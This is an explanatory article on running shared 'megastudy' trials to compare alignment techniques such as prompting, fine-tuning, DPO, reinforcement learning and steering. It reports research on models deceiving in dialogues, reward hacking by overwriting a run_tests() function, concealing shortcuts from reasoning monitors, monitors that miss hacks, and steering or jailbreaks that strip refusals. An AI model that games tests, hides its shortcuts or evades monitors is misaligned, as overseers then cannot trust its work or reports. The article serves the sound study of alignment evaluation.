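# Comparing many alignment techniques head to head in shared large-scale trials

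## Why separate studies cannot rank alignment techniques, and what a megastudy does instead

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI model behave as its developers and users intend, for example by answering honestly or refusing to help with a crime. Researchers have published many of them for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people who propose a technique usually also test it, and they choose the model, the tasks and the measure themselves. A megastudy, a design from behavioural science, tests many interventions in one experiment, with one population and one outcome measure, so that researchers can compare their effects directly. The same design can work for alignment techniques, with copies of a model and a shared set of test questions in place of human participants.

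Such a trial could compare very different kinds of techniques. Prompting adds text to the model's input, such as an instruction to be completely honest or a few examples of honest answers, without changing the model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the model's training on example answers of the sort developers want. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers during training, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the training algorithm makes highly graded answers more likely. Steering edits the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it computes an answer, usually by adding a fixed vector that researchers have extracted by contrasting honest with dishonest text.

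### Two results without a common scale

Research on deception shows the difficulty. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. In their simulated dialogues, one model plays a seller who knows five features of a house, and another plays a buyer deciding whether to visit it. Their measure, "belief misalignment", is how far the buyer's beliefs about the house move away from the truth during the conversation, normalised to a scale of 0 to 1. The trained model scored 0.11, and they report a 77.6% reduction in deception.

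That percentage depends on which model is used as the baseline. The paper compares the trained model's score of 0.11 with the 0.49 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. But the training started from the base model, which scored 0.42 in the same comparison, so the reduction from that starting point is 74%. Another table in the paper lists the base model's score on the house task as 0.37, which would make the reduction 70%. The training also used belief misalignment as the reward, so the algorithm optimised the same quantity the researchers used to score the result.

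*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested honesty prompts, fine-tuning, steering and other techniques on two Chinese Qwen3 models, using the same 90 questions for each technique. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The paper points out that earlier studies had tested such techniques on models that researchers had trained specifically to lie or conceal something, which may not resemble models whose falsehoods come from ordinary development.

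Suppose one of the Qwen3 techniques gains 20 points. There is no way to convert those points into a share of belief misalignment. The two measures also score omissions differently. If a seller never mentions the missing garage, the buyer's beliefs about it stay the same, so the belief measure records no change, whereas an answer about Tiananmen that leaves out the main facts loses points for incompleteness. Sharing a label does little to make the measures comparable. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), many tests described as measuring honesty actually measure accuracy, meaning whether the model's beliefs are correct.

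Subtracting each model's score without the technique corrects for the choice of model only if the technique has roughly the same effect on every model, and there is evidence that it need not. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a small blinded test of four prompts on three leading models. The prompt that explicitly asked for help with verification lifted one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. Similarly, when Abdulhai and colleagues tested an instruction to be truthful in the house dialogues, the misalignment of Google's gemma-2-27b was 0.33 with the instruction and 0.48 without it, while that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 0.75 with it and 0.67 without. Scores varied a good deal between dialogues, so the rise for Llama may be noise, but its score did not fall as we would expect from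 gemma's result.

The usual way to combine scattered studies is a meta-analysis, which pools their published results. It does not help much here because, as Duckworth and Milkman (2022) observe in *A guide to megastudies*, the pooled studies differ in their samples and settings, and often in their outcome measures. Duckworth and Milkman's alternative is to collect the interventions first and then test them all together.

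### The steps of a megastudy

Duckworth and Milkman, behavioural scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, define a megastudy as a "massive field experiment" that tests many different treatments "synchronously in one large sample using a common, objectively measured outcome". Each treatment or control is called an arm. Duckworth and Milkman illustrate the steps of a megastudy with a trial in Walmart's pharmacies that aimed to get more patients to have a flu shot in autumn 2020.

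The organisers began in March 2020 by sending a call for proposals to roughly 100 behavioural scientists, and received more than 30 designs. Such a call has to specify for all entrants which messages and incentives they may use, how often and for how long, and how many participants each arm will get. The organisers then merged similar ideas, checked with Walmart which ones were feasible, estimated which were likely to have an effect, and kept nine designs containing 22 different sets of text messages in total. Duckworth and Milkman also allow organisers who do not trust their own judgement to choose designs by drawing lots.

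All 22 message arms shared a single control group of patients who received no message. Running 22 separate experiments would have required 22 control groups, and sharing one means that every message is compared with the same baseline. The organisers assigned nearly 700,000 patients to the arms at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the message, including habits and attitudes that nobody measured, so a later difference in vaccinations must come from the message or from chance.

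Before the data come in, entrants and organisers should preregister their analyses by filing a dated plan of what they will compare and how. Duckworth and Milkman ask for one plan for each entrant's part and another for the whole trial. All arms must use the same outcome, and it must be available for every participant, whether or not they cooperate. Pharmacy vaccination records meet this condition, but step counts don't, because participants have to synchronise the counter, and a treatment that raises their motivation may also change who gets measured. The organisers then publish the results of every arm, including those that failed, which often go unpublished in separate studies. They also correct for the number of comparisons and for the winner's inflated score. In the Walmart trial, all 22 arms beat the control, and the best message told patients that a vaccine was waiting for them.

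The drawbacks of a megastudy are that its common limits exclude some ideas and that a fault in delivery can spoil dozens of experiments at once. Duckworth and Milkman do not want megastudies to replace ordinary experiments, which they consider far better suited to testing a single hypothesis. A megastudy is for someone who has to choose among many options.

### The gym study

The best-known megastudy is *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, which Milkman, Gromet and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2021. They worked with the American fitness chain 24 Hour Fitness. Thirty scientists from 15 universities, in small independent teams, designed four-week digital programmes to get members to exercise more. The outcome was the number of days per week a member visited the gym, which the chain already recorded.

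*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026), a statistical paper that reuses the released data, reports that the organisers randomised 62,746 members and analysed 61,293 of them, across 53 active arms and one control. The 4,992 members in the control received points worth $1.08 when they enrolled, but no workout schedule or other content after that. The 12 most successful programmes each had about 800 to 1,750 members.

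Of the 53 programmes, 24 did significantly better than the control. They added between 0.14 and 0.40 visits a week to a control average of 1.48, a gain of 9% to 27%. The top programme gave members a bonus for attending the next planned workout after missing one. The bonus was nine cents, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. Members also received a basic package of planning, text reminders and small payments for each visit, so the 27% gain is the effect of the package and the bonus together. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

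The study was better at distinguishing programmes from the control than from one another. The top two were 0.038 visits a week apart. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, a critique of the design, notes that only 13 of the 53 programmes differed significantly from any other programme, and that the winner was distinguishable from fewer than half of its rivals. The study therefore gave a chain a clear answer about whether such programmes work at all, but only a group of plausible candidates for which one to buy.

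Milkman and colleagues also asked behavioural practitioners, public health academics and lay people to forecast the effects. The forecasts were too high by around a factor of ten and were unrelated to how the programmes ranked. Milkman and colleagues argued that if nobody can predict what will work, it is better to test many things at once. Collins thinks the evidence is too thin to support that argument. Each forecaster judged only three programmes, each programme had 17 forecasts from lay people, nine from academics and five from practitioners, and no two of the predicted effects differed significantly. Noisy forecasts of noisy results would look unrelated to them even if the forecasters had some skill. In the Walmart trial, where forecasters judged all 22 arms, lay people's predictions correlated with the results at 0.6, but those of the scientists who had contributed the messages did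 not correlate with them. Since then, forecasts by AI models have correlated strongly with measured effects in some settings, and *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends using them to plan megastudies.

So forecasting might still help organisers decide which techniques to include. For alignment, the designers' failure to forecast results matters most, because a technique's designers currently are usually the ones who decide how to test it.

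Other researchers have adopted the design. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (2025) applies it to mental health, and mentions an earlier trial that tested 25 brief online interventions to reduce partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes on 32,059 Americans.

### What the megastudy took from machine learning

Duckworth and Milkman list the common task framework of machine learning among the ideas on which the megastudy builds. In that framework, an organiser publishes a dataset and a task, competitors train systems on the data, and a referee scores every system by the same rule on test data the competitors have not seen. *What we learn when we test everything* (Collins, 2024) describes the contest Netflix opened in October 2006, which offered $1 million for predicting film ratings 10% more accurately than the company's own model. By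 the following June, more than 20,000 teams had registered and 2,000 had submitted predictions, and a team claimed the prize in 2009. The ImageNet image-recognition contest worked similarly, and a neural network's win in 2012 convinced much of the field that such networks were the most promising approach.

Such a contest ranks finished systems. If one team's system beats another's by two points, the cause may be a better algorithm, a larger model, more data, or another month of tuning. Netflix didn't need to know which, but someone studying DPO's effect on a model would. A megastudy adds an untreated control and random assignment, so that any difference between an arm and the control reflects only the intervention and chance. It also adds preregistration and a requirement to report every arm.

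Common tasks in machine learning are usually open to anyone, and entrants can return with improved versions. The megastudies that Collins discusses lost both features, since they drew on a fairly narrow circle of behavioural scientists and ran only once. He would like to see the gym trial repeated every year with open entry, though he warns that interventions might then become tailored to the peculiarities of one gym and its members. A trial of alignment techniques could combine the open entry of machine learning's common tasks with the proper control of a megastudy.

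### From gym members to training runs and test items

In an AI trial, the organisers can make as many exact copies of the starting model as they like. They apply each technique to its own copy and leave one copy untreated as a control. Instead of measuring many gym members, they repeat the training run and score each model on many test items, each a single prompt or scenario. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same technique with a new seed produces a somewhat different model.

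A simple way to write the score of technique *a*, in training run *r*, on item *i*, is

score(*a*, *r*, *i*) = *m*(*i*) + *t*(*a*) + *s*(*a*, *i*) + *u*(*a*, *r*) + *e*(*a*, *r*, *i*).

Here *m*(*i*) is the untreated model's average score on the item, and *t*(*a*) is the technique's average effect, which the trial is meant to estimate. The term *s*(*a*, *i*) is how much the technique's effect on that item differs from its average effect. The term *u*(*a*, *r*) is random variation from the training run, and *e*(*a*, *r*, *i*) is random variation in the single answer, since models usually pick their words partly at random.

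In the gym study, most of the noise in comparing arms comes from *m*, a person's ordinary habit of exercise. Each member can be in only one arm, so one arm's members may happen to be keener than another's, and only large numbers even this out. Subtracting each member's earlier attendance helps, but not enough. The figures in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* show that the change in weekly visits still varied between members with a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.3, about three times the effect of the best programme. In a trial of alignment techniques, the same test item can go to every arm. When two techniques are tested on the same item, *m*(*i*) is the same in both scores and drops out of the difference. A person who tried several exercise programmes in a row would carry effects from one to the next, but each copy of the model starts afresh, so reusing an item does not cause this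 problem.

The copies are already identical, so the organisers don't need random assignment to make them alike on average. They still need randomness to draw the items from a larger pool, to pick the seeds before anyone knows which ones turn out well, and to shuffle the answers so that a judge cannot tell which arm they came from.

Adding more items averages out *s* and *e* but not *u*, because a lucky run is lucky on all its items together. Ten thousand prompts put to one trained model still test only one run, so reducing *u* requires new runs with new seeds. Prompting involves no training, so *u* drops out and the organisers collect repeated answers instead. For steering, they can extract the vector again from fresh examples.

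Some ordinary papers already use parts of this design. Abdulhai and colleagues trained the same base model in several ways and scored all the versions on the house task. Plain SFT scored 0.37, SFT on filtered dialogues 0.25, and the best reinforcement learning method 0.11. These three scores can be compared directly. The prompting results cannot, because the team gave the truthful instruction to two other, larger models, so gemma's 0.33 reflects both the instruction and the change of model. A megastudy would have given the instruction to a copy of the same Llama model without further training. It would also have let outsiders enter techniques, whereas one team selected and built all the techniques in this study.

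A shared trial removes several obstacles to ranking techniques: different starting models, questions, and measures, missing or mismatched controls, and unpublished failures. It needs a rule, fixed in advance, for counting crashed runs and unreadable answers, much as a human trial needs one for dropouts, because discarding an arm's failures makes it look better than it is.

A megastudy still has other problems. Each arm tests only one version of a technique, made by particular people with particular settings. Collins illustrates this with the weakest message in an earlier vaccination megastudy, a clumsily worded claim that a flu shot was an easy way to be healthy. Its poor result is little evidence about appeals to health in general. Similarly, a badly tuned DPO arm is little evidence about DPO, and the organisers can reduce this risk only by having people who know a technique well prepare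 it. The shared measure is another risk. If the honesty test actually measures accuracy, the ranking will be consistent but useless for choosing an honest model.

The gym study averaged over some 61,000 different people, so its averages can reasonably be expected to hold for other members like them. A trial that copies one starting model has thousands of test items but only one model in its sample, and extra items make the ranking more reliable for that model only. Collins sees this as a problem with the whole method, because the more results depend on context, the more a shared trial is needed and the less its ranking applies elsewhere. The verification prompt that took one model to the top of the scale and did nothing for another suggests that alignment techniques may depend on context a good deal. Organisers can test this by entering a second starting model and running every arm again.

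## The shared model, task set and measure

Starting every arm from a copy of the same model removes only one source of unfairness. The arms can still differ in training data, computing power, the number of settings tried, and the skill of the people running them. The organisers must also choose the test items and a rule for turning many scores into one ranking, and either choice can change which technique comes first.

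### What has to be equal

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, held more constant than most comparisons do. Li implemented 51 training algorithms in one program. Each algorithm supplies only its loss function, the quantity that training reduces, and all of them share the code that loads the model, orders the data and updates the weights. In the main comparison, eight of the algorithms start from the same Qwen 2.5 models and train them on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems.

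Even so, the arms did not get the same data. SFT trained on the dataset's own correct solutions, while DPO and its relatives trained on pairs of answers that the model had generated for the same problems. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SFT scored 54.4% and DPO 49.1%, and part of that gap may come from the better quality of the dataset's solutions. SFT uses single answers and DPO uses pairs, so their data cannot be identical, but organisers can take both from one source, for instance by giving SFT only the preferred answers from DPO's pairs.

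The methods also used unequal amounts of computing power. SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, came first on the same model with 58.0%, but took about six times as long to train as SFT. The comparison is fair if the question is which algorithm gets more out of the same problems. But a developer with a fixed budget would want to know how well SFT could do with six times the training time, or with six attempts at finding good settings.

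The skill of the implementers is harder to equalise. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) write in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* that a neutral comparison needs authors who are equally experienced with all the methods. They suggest checking the authors' publication lists, though these give only a partial picture. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms for training models on human preferences, and few teams could know all 17 equally well. Spangher's team talked at length with the methods' developers before choosing which settings to vary. Spangher also co-wrote the paper that introduced one of the algorithms, DRO, although it finished in the middle of the ranking.

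Even if each technique's advocates prepare their own arm, some will put in far more work than others, so the organisers still have to limit how many attempts each group gets.

### Default settings or tuning

Every training algorithm has settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Li used published defaults when comparing 20 variants of DPO, arguing that practitioners usually do the same and that tuning every variant would multiply the compute required. Li trained each variant five times, for a total of 100 runs. Trying 27 combinations of settings for each variant, with five runs per combination, would have taken 2,700 runs.

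Defaults favour techniques that work well without adjustment, and a setting that suited one model may suit another badly. The same value can also have different effects in different formulas. DPO and one of its variants, SimPO, each have a setting called β, which Li set to 0.1 for both. SimPO compares the average log-probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) in the preferred answer with the average in the rejected answer. It trains the model to make β times the difference exceed a margin, which Li set at 0.5. With β at 0.1, the difference has to exceed 5, so the preferred answer's tokens must be more than about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected answer's. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, so a difference of 5 is much easier to reach.

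SimPO came last of the 20 variants in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its settings may partly explain this, although it came first with the same settings in a 7-billion-parameter model. Li thinks tuning probably would not have changed the main finding that no variant reliably beat ordinary DPO.

Spangher and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, took the opposite approach. They gave every algorithm the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings. Two of these were the same for all algorithms: the learning rate, and the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The third was specific to the algorithm. The study took more than 3,500 training runs on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the other was to give answers that people would find helpful and harmless. A larger Gemma model then judged,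 on 200 prompts, whether the trained model's answer was better than the starting model's. These are the win rates for some of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it trains the model | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Samples a group of answers and favours those with above-average reward | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | Favours the preferred answer in pairs collected during training | 69% | 69% |
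| REINFORCE with baseline | Favours answers by how far their reward exceeds the expected reward | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | Works like DPO, with a different loss function | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | Imitates the best of several sampled answers | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | Favours answers in proportion to their reward | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | Limits how far each update can move the model | 58% | 59% |
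| DQN | Learns to predict the reward that each choice leads to | 35% | 42% |

A rate of 50% means training made no difference, so DQN made the model worse. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline did well on both tasks, while PPO, once the standard choice, was mediocre.

The ranking of the top algorithms is uncertain. The team estimates that the judge is right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model whose answers were always better would win just 70% of the comparisons, and a true gap of ten points between two algorithms would shrink to four. Several algorithms scored 68% or 69%, so close to this limit that the test could hardly separate them. GRPO scored 75%, which is above the limit. With only 200 prompts, that may be luck, or the judge may have favoured something in GRPO's summaries other than their quality.

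The search over settings was also coarse. The best learning rates tended to be the lowest ones tried, so even lower ones might have worked better. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that more work on any single algorithm might have improved its result.

A finer search takes more computing and also makes it more likely that the chosen setting scored well by chance. Suppose 27 settings are equally good and random variation in their scores has a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring setting will then look about two points better than it really is. Organisers can remove this false gain by choosing the settings on one set of items and scoring the arm on another. An arm that tried more settings may still have found a truly better one, so every arm also needs the same number of tuning runs. A reasonable compromise is to fix that number and publish each arm's score with default settings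 next to its tuned score.

The arms also need to be tuned for the same goal. SafeLoRA and SaLoRA are two methods for keeping a model safe while fine-tuning it for a new task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the papers introducing these methods used different settings, harmful questions and judges. They propose choosing each arm's settings by accuracy on the new task, as a developer would, and then comparing safety.

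### How the task set decides the ranking

In Spangher and colleagues' study, IPO tied for second place on summaries but came 13th of 18 algorithms on helpful and harmless answers. Researchers who tested only summaries would have recommended it. The paper's abstract lists IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms, but the 13th-place result contradicts that.

In Li's study, how much the algorithm mattered depended on the test. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores of five algorithms spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K. The same trained models spanned only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. SGRPO dropped from first on GSM8K to fourth on MATH, and SimPO rose from last to second. Li describes this as an inversion of the ranking, but the order on MATH is probably noise. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.6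 points, which is more than the whole spread. The results better support the conclusion that the algorithms differed on the kind of problem they trained on, but not measurably on harder ones.

Two tests of the same property can give opposite results on whether a technique helps or harms. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks and then sent them 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. Llama Guard, a judge model, classified all the answers as harmful or not. After training on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, Llama-8B gave harmful answers less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of requests selected for being plainly malicious. A researcher who used only SORRY-Bench would have reported that maths training makes the model safer.

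Because the task set affects the ranking, organisers should choose it to reflect the uses they care about, before they see any results. They should also publish the scores for each test separately so that readers with other uses can form their own ranking.

### Side effects on behaviours nobody targeted

A technique that improves one behaviour can damage another, and a trial that measures only the target behaviour will miss the damage. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods for such damage on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used 18 datasets grouped into nine "perspectives", including refusal, hallucination, bias, reasoning and social behaviours. In each experiment they steered the model on one perspective and measured the effect on all the others.

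Two of the methods, DIM and ACE, remove a direction from the model's activations, and the other three, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a vector. Siu and colleagues tried the same range of layers for all five, but they also tried several strengths for the adding methods, which gave those methods more attempts. The aim in the refusal experiments was to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, as an attacker would. Despite getting fewer attempts, DIM and ACE had the strongest effects, removing more than half of the refusals on Llama and Qwen.

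No ranking of the five methods held across perspectives. The order was different for hallucination, and it also depended on the model. PCA gave the best balance of benefit and side effects on Llama, but it increased hallucination on Gemma. For reducing bias, LAT had the best balance on Gemma and Qwen and the worst on Llama.

The side effects were largest on social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, where performance fell by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' agreement with political statements, by 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Rerunning a few knowledge and reasoning tests, the usual check for damage, would have shown almost nothing wrong.

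Checks on closely related behaviours can also miss damage if the prompts are too easy. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to stop models from refusing innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. On Llama-8B, four of the five left refusals of ordinary harmful requests nearly unchanged. But when they put jailbreaks, texts designed to get around safety training, in front of the harmful requests, the model's safety score fell from 0.55 before steering to between 0.25 and 0.36 afterwards, depending on the method. This happened even though they had included refusals of harmful requests among the examples the methods were meant to preserve.

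### Tests with a known true answer

Honesty is difficult to measure because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. One solution is for researchers to deliberately make models dishonest, so that they know what each model is hiding. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a comparison that used such models to test techniques for making a model answer honestly and for detecting its lies. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a review of the month's research, reports that the comparison used 32 purpose-built models.

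In five settings, the models made statements they supposedly believed to be false. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the work, simple techniques did best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking the model separately whether its earlier statement was a lie detected lies well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. This means that a randomly chosen lie looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement in 82% to 88% of pairs.

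The design depends on the models believing the opposite of what they say. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving and published by the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that this often fails. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words automatically. The team surveyed seven families of purpose-built models, and a post about the paper reports that most of them offered only limited evidence of the hidden belief. Their creators had usually checked only that the models made the false statements.

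If a model doesn't believe the correct answer, its wrong answer isn't a lie, and the scores for lie detection and honesty training don't measure what they are meant to. A lie detector that doesn't flag the answer would be right, but the trial would count it as a failure. Honesty training that gets the model to answer correctly might have taught it a fact instead of making it honest. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose beliefs they verified, and a shared trial would do better to start from models like these.

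The range of lies also matters. In a later study published by Anthropic, detectors trained on examples of lies barely beat a simple prompt on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and larger models with a prompt often did better. The study also notes that a detector can only score assertions, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false.

### Turning many scores into one ranking

The simplest measure is the raw rate, such as the share of answers that are honest. On a single test it is all a ranking needs. When a trial combines several tests, a gain of five points on one may be much harder to achieve than on another. Siu and colleagues therefore divide each gain by the room that was left for improvement:

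headroom closed = (score with the technique − score without it) / (1 − score without it).

A rise from 40% to 70% closes half of the headroom, and so does a rise from 90% to 95%. Dividing by the headroom gives more weight to tests on which the untreated model already did well, where noise also distorts the result most. With 500 items, the standard error of a score near 95% is about one point, or a fifth of the headroom. Near 50% it is about two points, or less than a twentieth. Gains are also capped at 100% of the headroom, but losses can be larger. A technique that lowers a score from 95% to 85% gets −200%, which can cancel its gains on several other tests.

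The organisers then have to average the results. The arithmetic mean adds up the values and divides by their number, so a large gain on one test can make up for a small one elsewhere. The geometric mean multiplies the values and takes the root (the square root for two tests), which rewards evenness. Suppose the untreated model scores 40% on a test of flattery and 90% on a test of deception, where higher is better:

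| | Flattery test | Deception test | Arithmetic mean of headroom closed | Geometric mean of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 76% (closes 60%) | 91% (closes 10%) | 35% | 24% |
| Technique B | 58% (closes 30%) | 93% (closes 30%) | 30% | 30% |

Technique A scores higher on the arithmetic mean, and technique B scores higher on the geometric mean. The geometric mean is the better choice if a serious weakness in either behaviour would make the model unfit for use, and the arithmetic mean is better if progress on one behaviour can make up for a lack of progress on the other.

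The geometric mean can't be used when a technique makes something worse. If A had scored 89% on deception, it would have closed −10% of the headroom, and its geometric mean would be the square root of a negative number. Organisers can replace such results with a small positive number, but the score then depends heavily on which number they pick. A floor of 1% would give A a mean of 8%, and a floor of 0.1% would give it 2%. The difference between 89% and 91% could easily be chance, so a trial that uses the geometric mean needs many items and a floor fixed in advance.

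Nießl and colleagues measured how far such decisions can move a ranking. They took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients and produced 288 rankings by varying the selection of datasets, the performance measure, the treatment of missing results and the way of combining scores. Eight of the methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others reached second place. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, reached third.

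The datasets and the performance measure had the largest influence overall, though the biggest shift from any single change came from using the median instead of the mean. For 11 of the 13 methods, someone could reach the method's best possible rank, or one place below it, by adjusting the choices one at a time and always keeping whichever option favoured the method. This can happen without cheating, simply because someone tries a second way of averaging after the first gives an odd result. Organisers can prevent it by writing down the whole rule before the trial.

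### A separate score for lost capability

A technique can make a model safer by making it less useful, and averaging the two effects would hide that tradeoff. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report accuracy and harmfulness separately. When they fine-tuned Llama-8B on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 46% to 68%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes after training so that they interfere less with the model's safety training, gave different results depending on which version of the model the team selected. The most accurate version had 68% accuracy and 3.2% harmful answers. The safest version, which would rank first on harmfulness alone, had 2.5% harmful answers but 50% accuracy, so it had lost most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

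Siu and colleagues also measure side effects separately from the main effect, as the square root of the average squared change across all the untargeted datasets. They do not divide these changes by headroom, since a rise of one point from 99% would then count as much as a rise of 100 points from 0%. Squaring removes the sign, so an accidental improvement counts as a side effect just as damage does. When PCA reduced hallucination on Llama, it also improved some social behaviours, which raised its side-effect score.

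They also divide the main effect by the side effects, but this ratio can mislead. A method that closes 8% of the headroom and shifts other behaviours by 1% gets a ratio of 8, while one that closes 50% and shifts them by 10% gets 5. LAT's ratios above 7 for bias also come with a small main effect, since no method closed as much as 20% of the headroom there. For choosing a technique, it is more useful to set limits on lost capability and damage to other behaviours, then rank the arms within those limits by main effect.

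### When the measure improves and the behaviour does not

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being measured. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-4B on multiple-choice science questions, versions of the model also answered safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, and the measured share of harmful answers rose from 27% before training to 49% in the most accurate version. A judge that looked only for dangerous instructions would make the opposite error and give a broken model a nearly perfect safety score. The team recommends always reporting a measure of how coherent the answers are.

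Refusals are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with a warning or harmless general information. In Llama-1B, trained on general instructions, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and last rounds of training, while the share of requests it complied with rose. Counting refusals instead of harmful answers would therefore have shown a decline in safety rather than an improvement.

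Training on a measure makes the problem worse, because the model can learn to change little besides what the measure detects. Suppose a model takes a shortcut, such as hard-coding the answers a test expects, on 40 of 100 tasks, and mentions it in its written reasoning on 30 of those 40. Its developers then penalise it in training for every shortcut its reasoning mentions. If the model still takes 40 shortcuts afterwards but mentions only 10, anyone who counts them by reading the reasoning will see a fall of two thirds.

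A shared trial would reward the same concealment if it relied on the model's own account of its work to detect shortcuts. The organisers would have to look for shortcuts in the work itself, for example by checking whether the code solves the problem or only passes the tests the model could see.

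## Control conditions

A technique's effect is the difference between its score and a control's score, so the choice of control determines what a trial measures. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 5,000 honest answers and it then lies less often. Comparing it with the untreated model shows the combined effect of everything the team did, and part of that effect may have nothing to do with honesty. Training on 5,000 examples of almost anything could make the model's answers shorter or change their style, and the judge may prefer them for that reason.

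A placebo is the same treatment without the part that is supposed to work. For fine-tuning, it can be an equal amount of harmless data on an unrelated subject. For steering, it can be a random direction of the same length as the steering vector, because pushing activations in any direction disturbs the model. For reinforcement learning, it can be a random reward.

A technique can beat both the untreated model and the placebo and still not be worth using if a plain instruction in the prompt works just as well. A trial should therefore include such an instruction as a control. Developers usually already use some technique, and they need to know whether a new one improves on it when both get the same amount of tuning.

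It also helps to know how much of the problem remains after a technique is applied. An ideal reference for this is a model trained in conditions where the problem never arises. Such a model is rarely available outside experiments, but organisers who create the problem themselves can also train a model without it.

### A reward-hacking trial with two references

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, Aria Wong and colleagues compared ways to prevent this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems from Leetcode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution. In the environment with the loophole, the model could write its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one and could pass any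 solution.

The trial had two main controls. The unprotected models trained with the loophole and no intervention. They found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards hacked in 79% of answers to test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. The loophole-free models trained on the same problems with the loophole removed, and hacked about 0% of the time. Before any training, the hacking rate was 0.09%.

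Most of the interventions relied on a monitor that flags suspected hacks. A penalty subtracts reward from flagged answers, while screening drops them from the training data. Wong and colleagues tried each with five monitors: a perfect one that had access to the real test results, two copies of it altered to be wrong 10% and 30% of the time respectively, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds a request to hack to the training prompts and removes it afterwards, in the hope that the model won't hack unasked. They ran every arm with three random seeds.

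With the perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening, and both arms solved significantly more problems than the loophole-free models. With the 90% accurate monitor, the model learned to hack in one of the three penalty runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. This happened because, on problems the model couldn't solve, hacking still had a higher average reward than an ordinary wrong answer. A hack earned 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't, or 0.8 on average, while a wrong answer earned 0.5.

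The probe was correct only 80% of the time during training, but the penalty based on it held the hacking rate at 0%. Screening with the probe failed in one run of three. The judge was correct about half the time. Its penalty still gave some protection, but screening with it failed in two runs of three. Both judge arms learned significantly less programming than the arms with the probe or the perfect monitor. Results from inoculation prompting varied widely, and the prompt that protected best reduced programming performance the most. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a comparison in a different environment, also found that penalties preserved performance on the real task better than inoculation prompting did.

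Wong and colleagues averaged the 30 scores for each of 113 test problems (three seeds with ten answers each), then compared arms using a t-test paired by problem, with a significance threshold of 0.01. This tests whether a difference would hold up on new problems, but not whether it would hold up in new training runs, because the averaging hides the variation between seeds. When one run in three goes wrong, that variation is probably the larger uncertainty.

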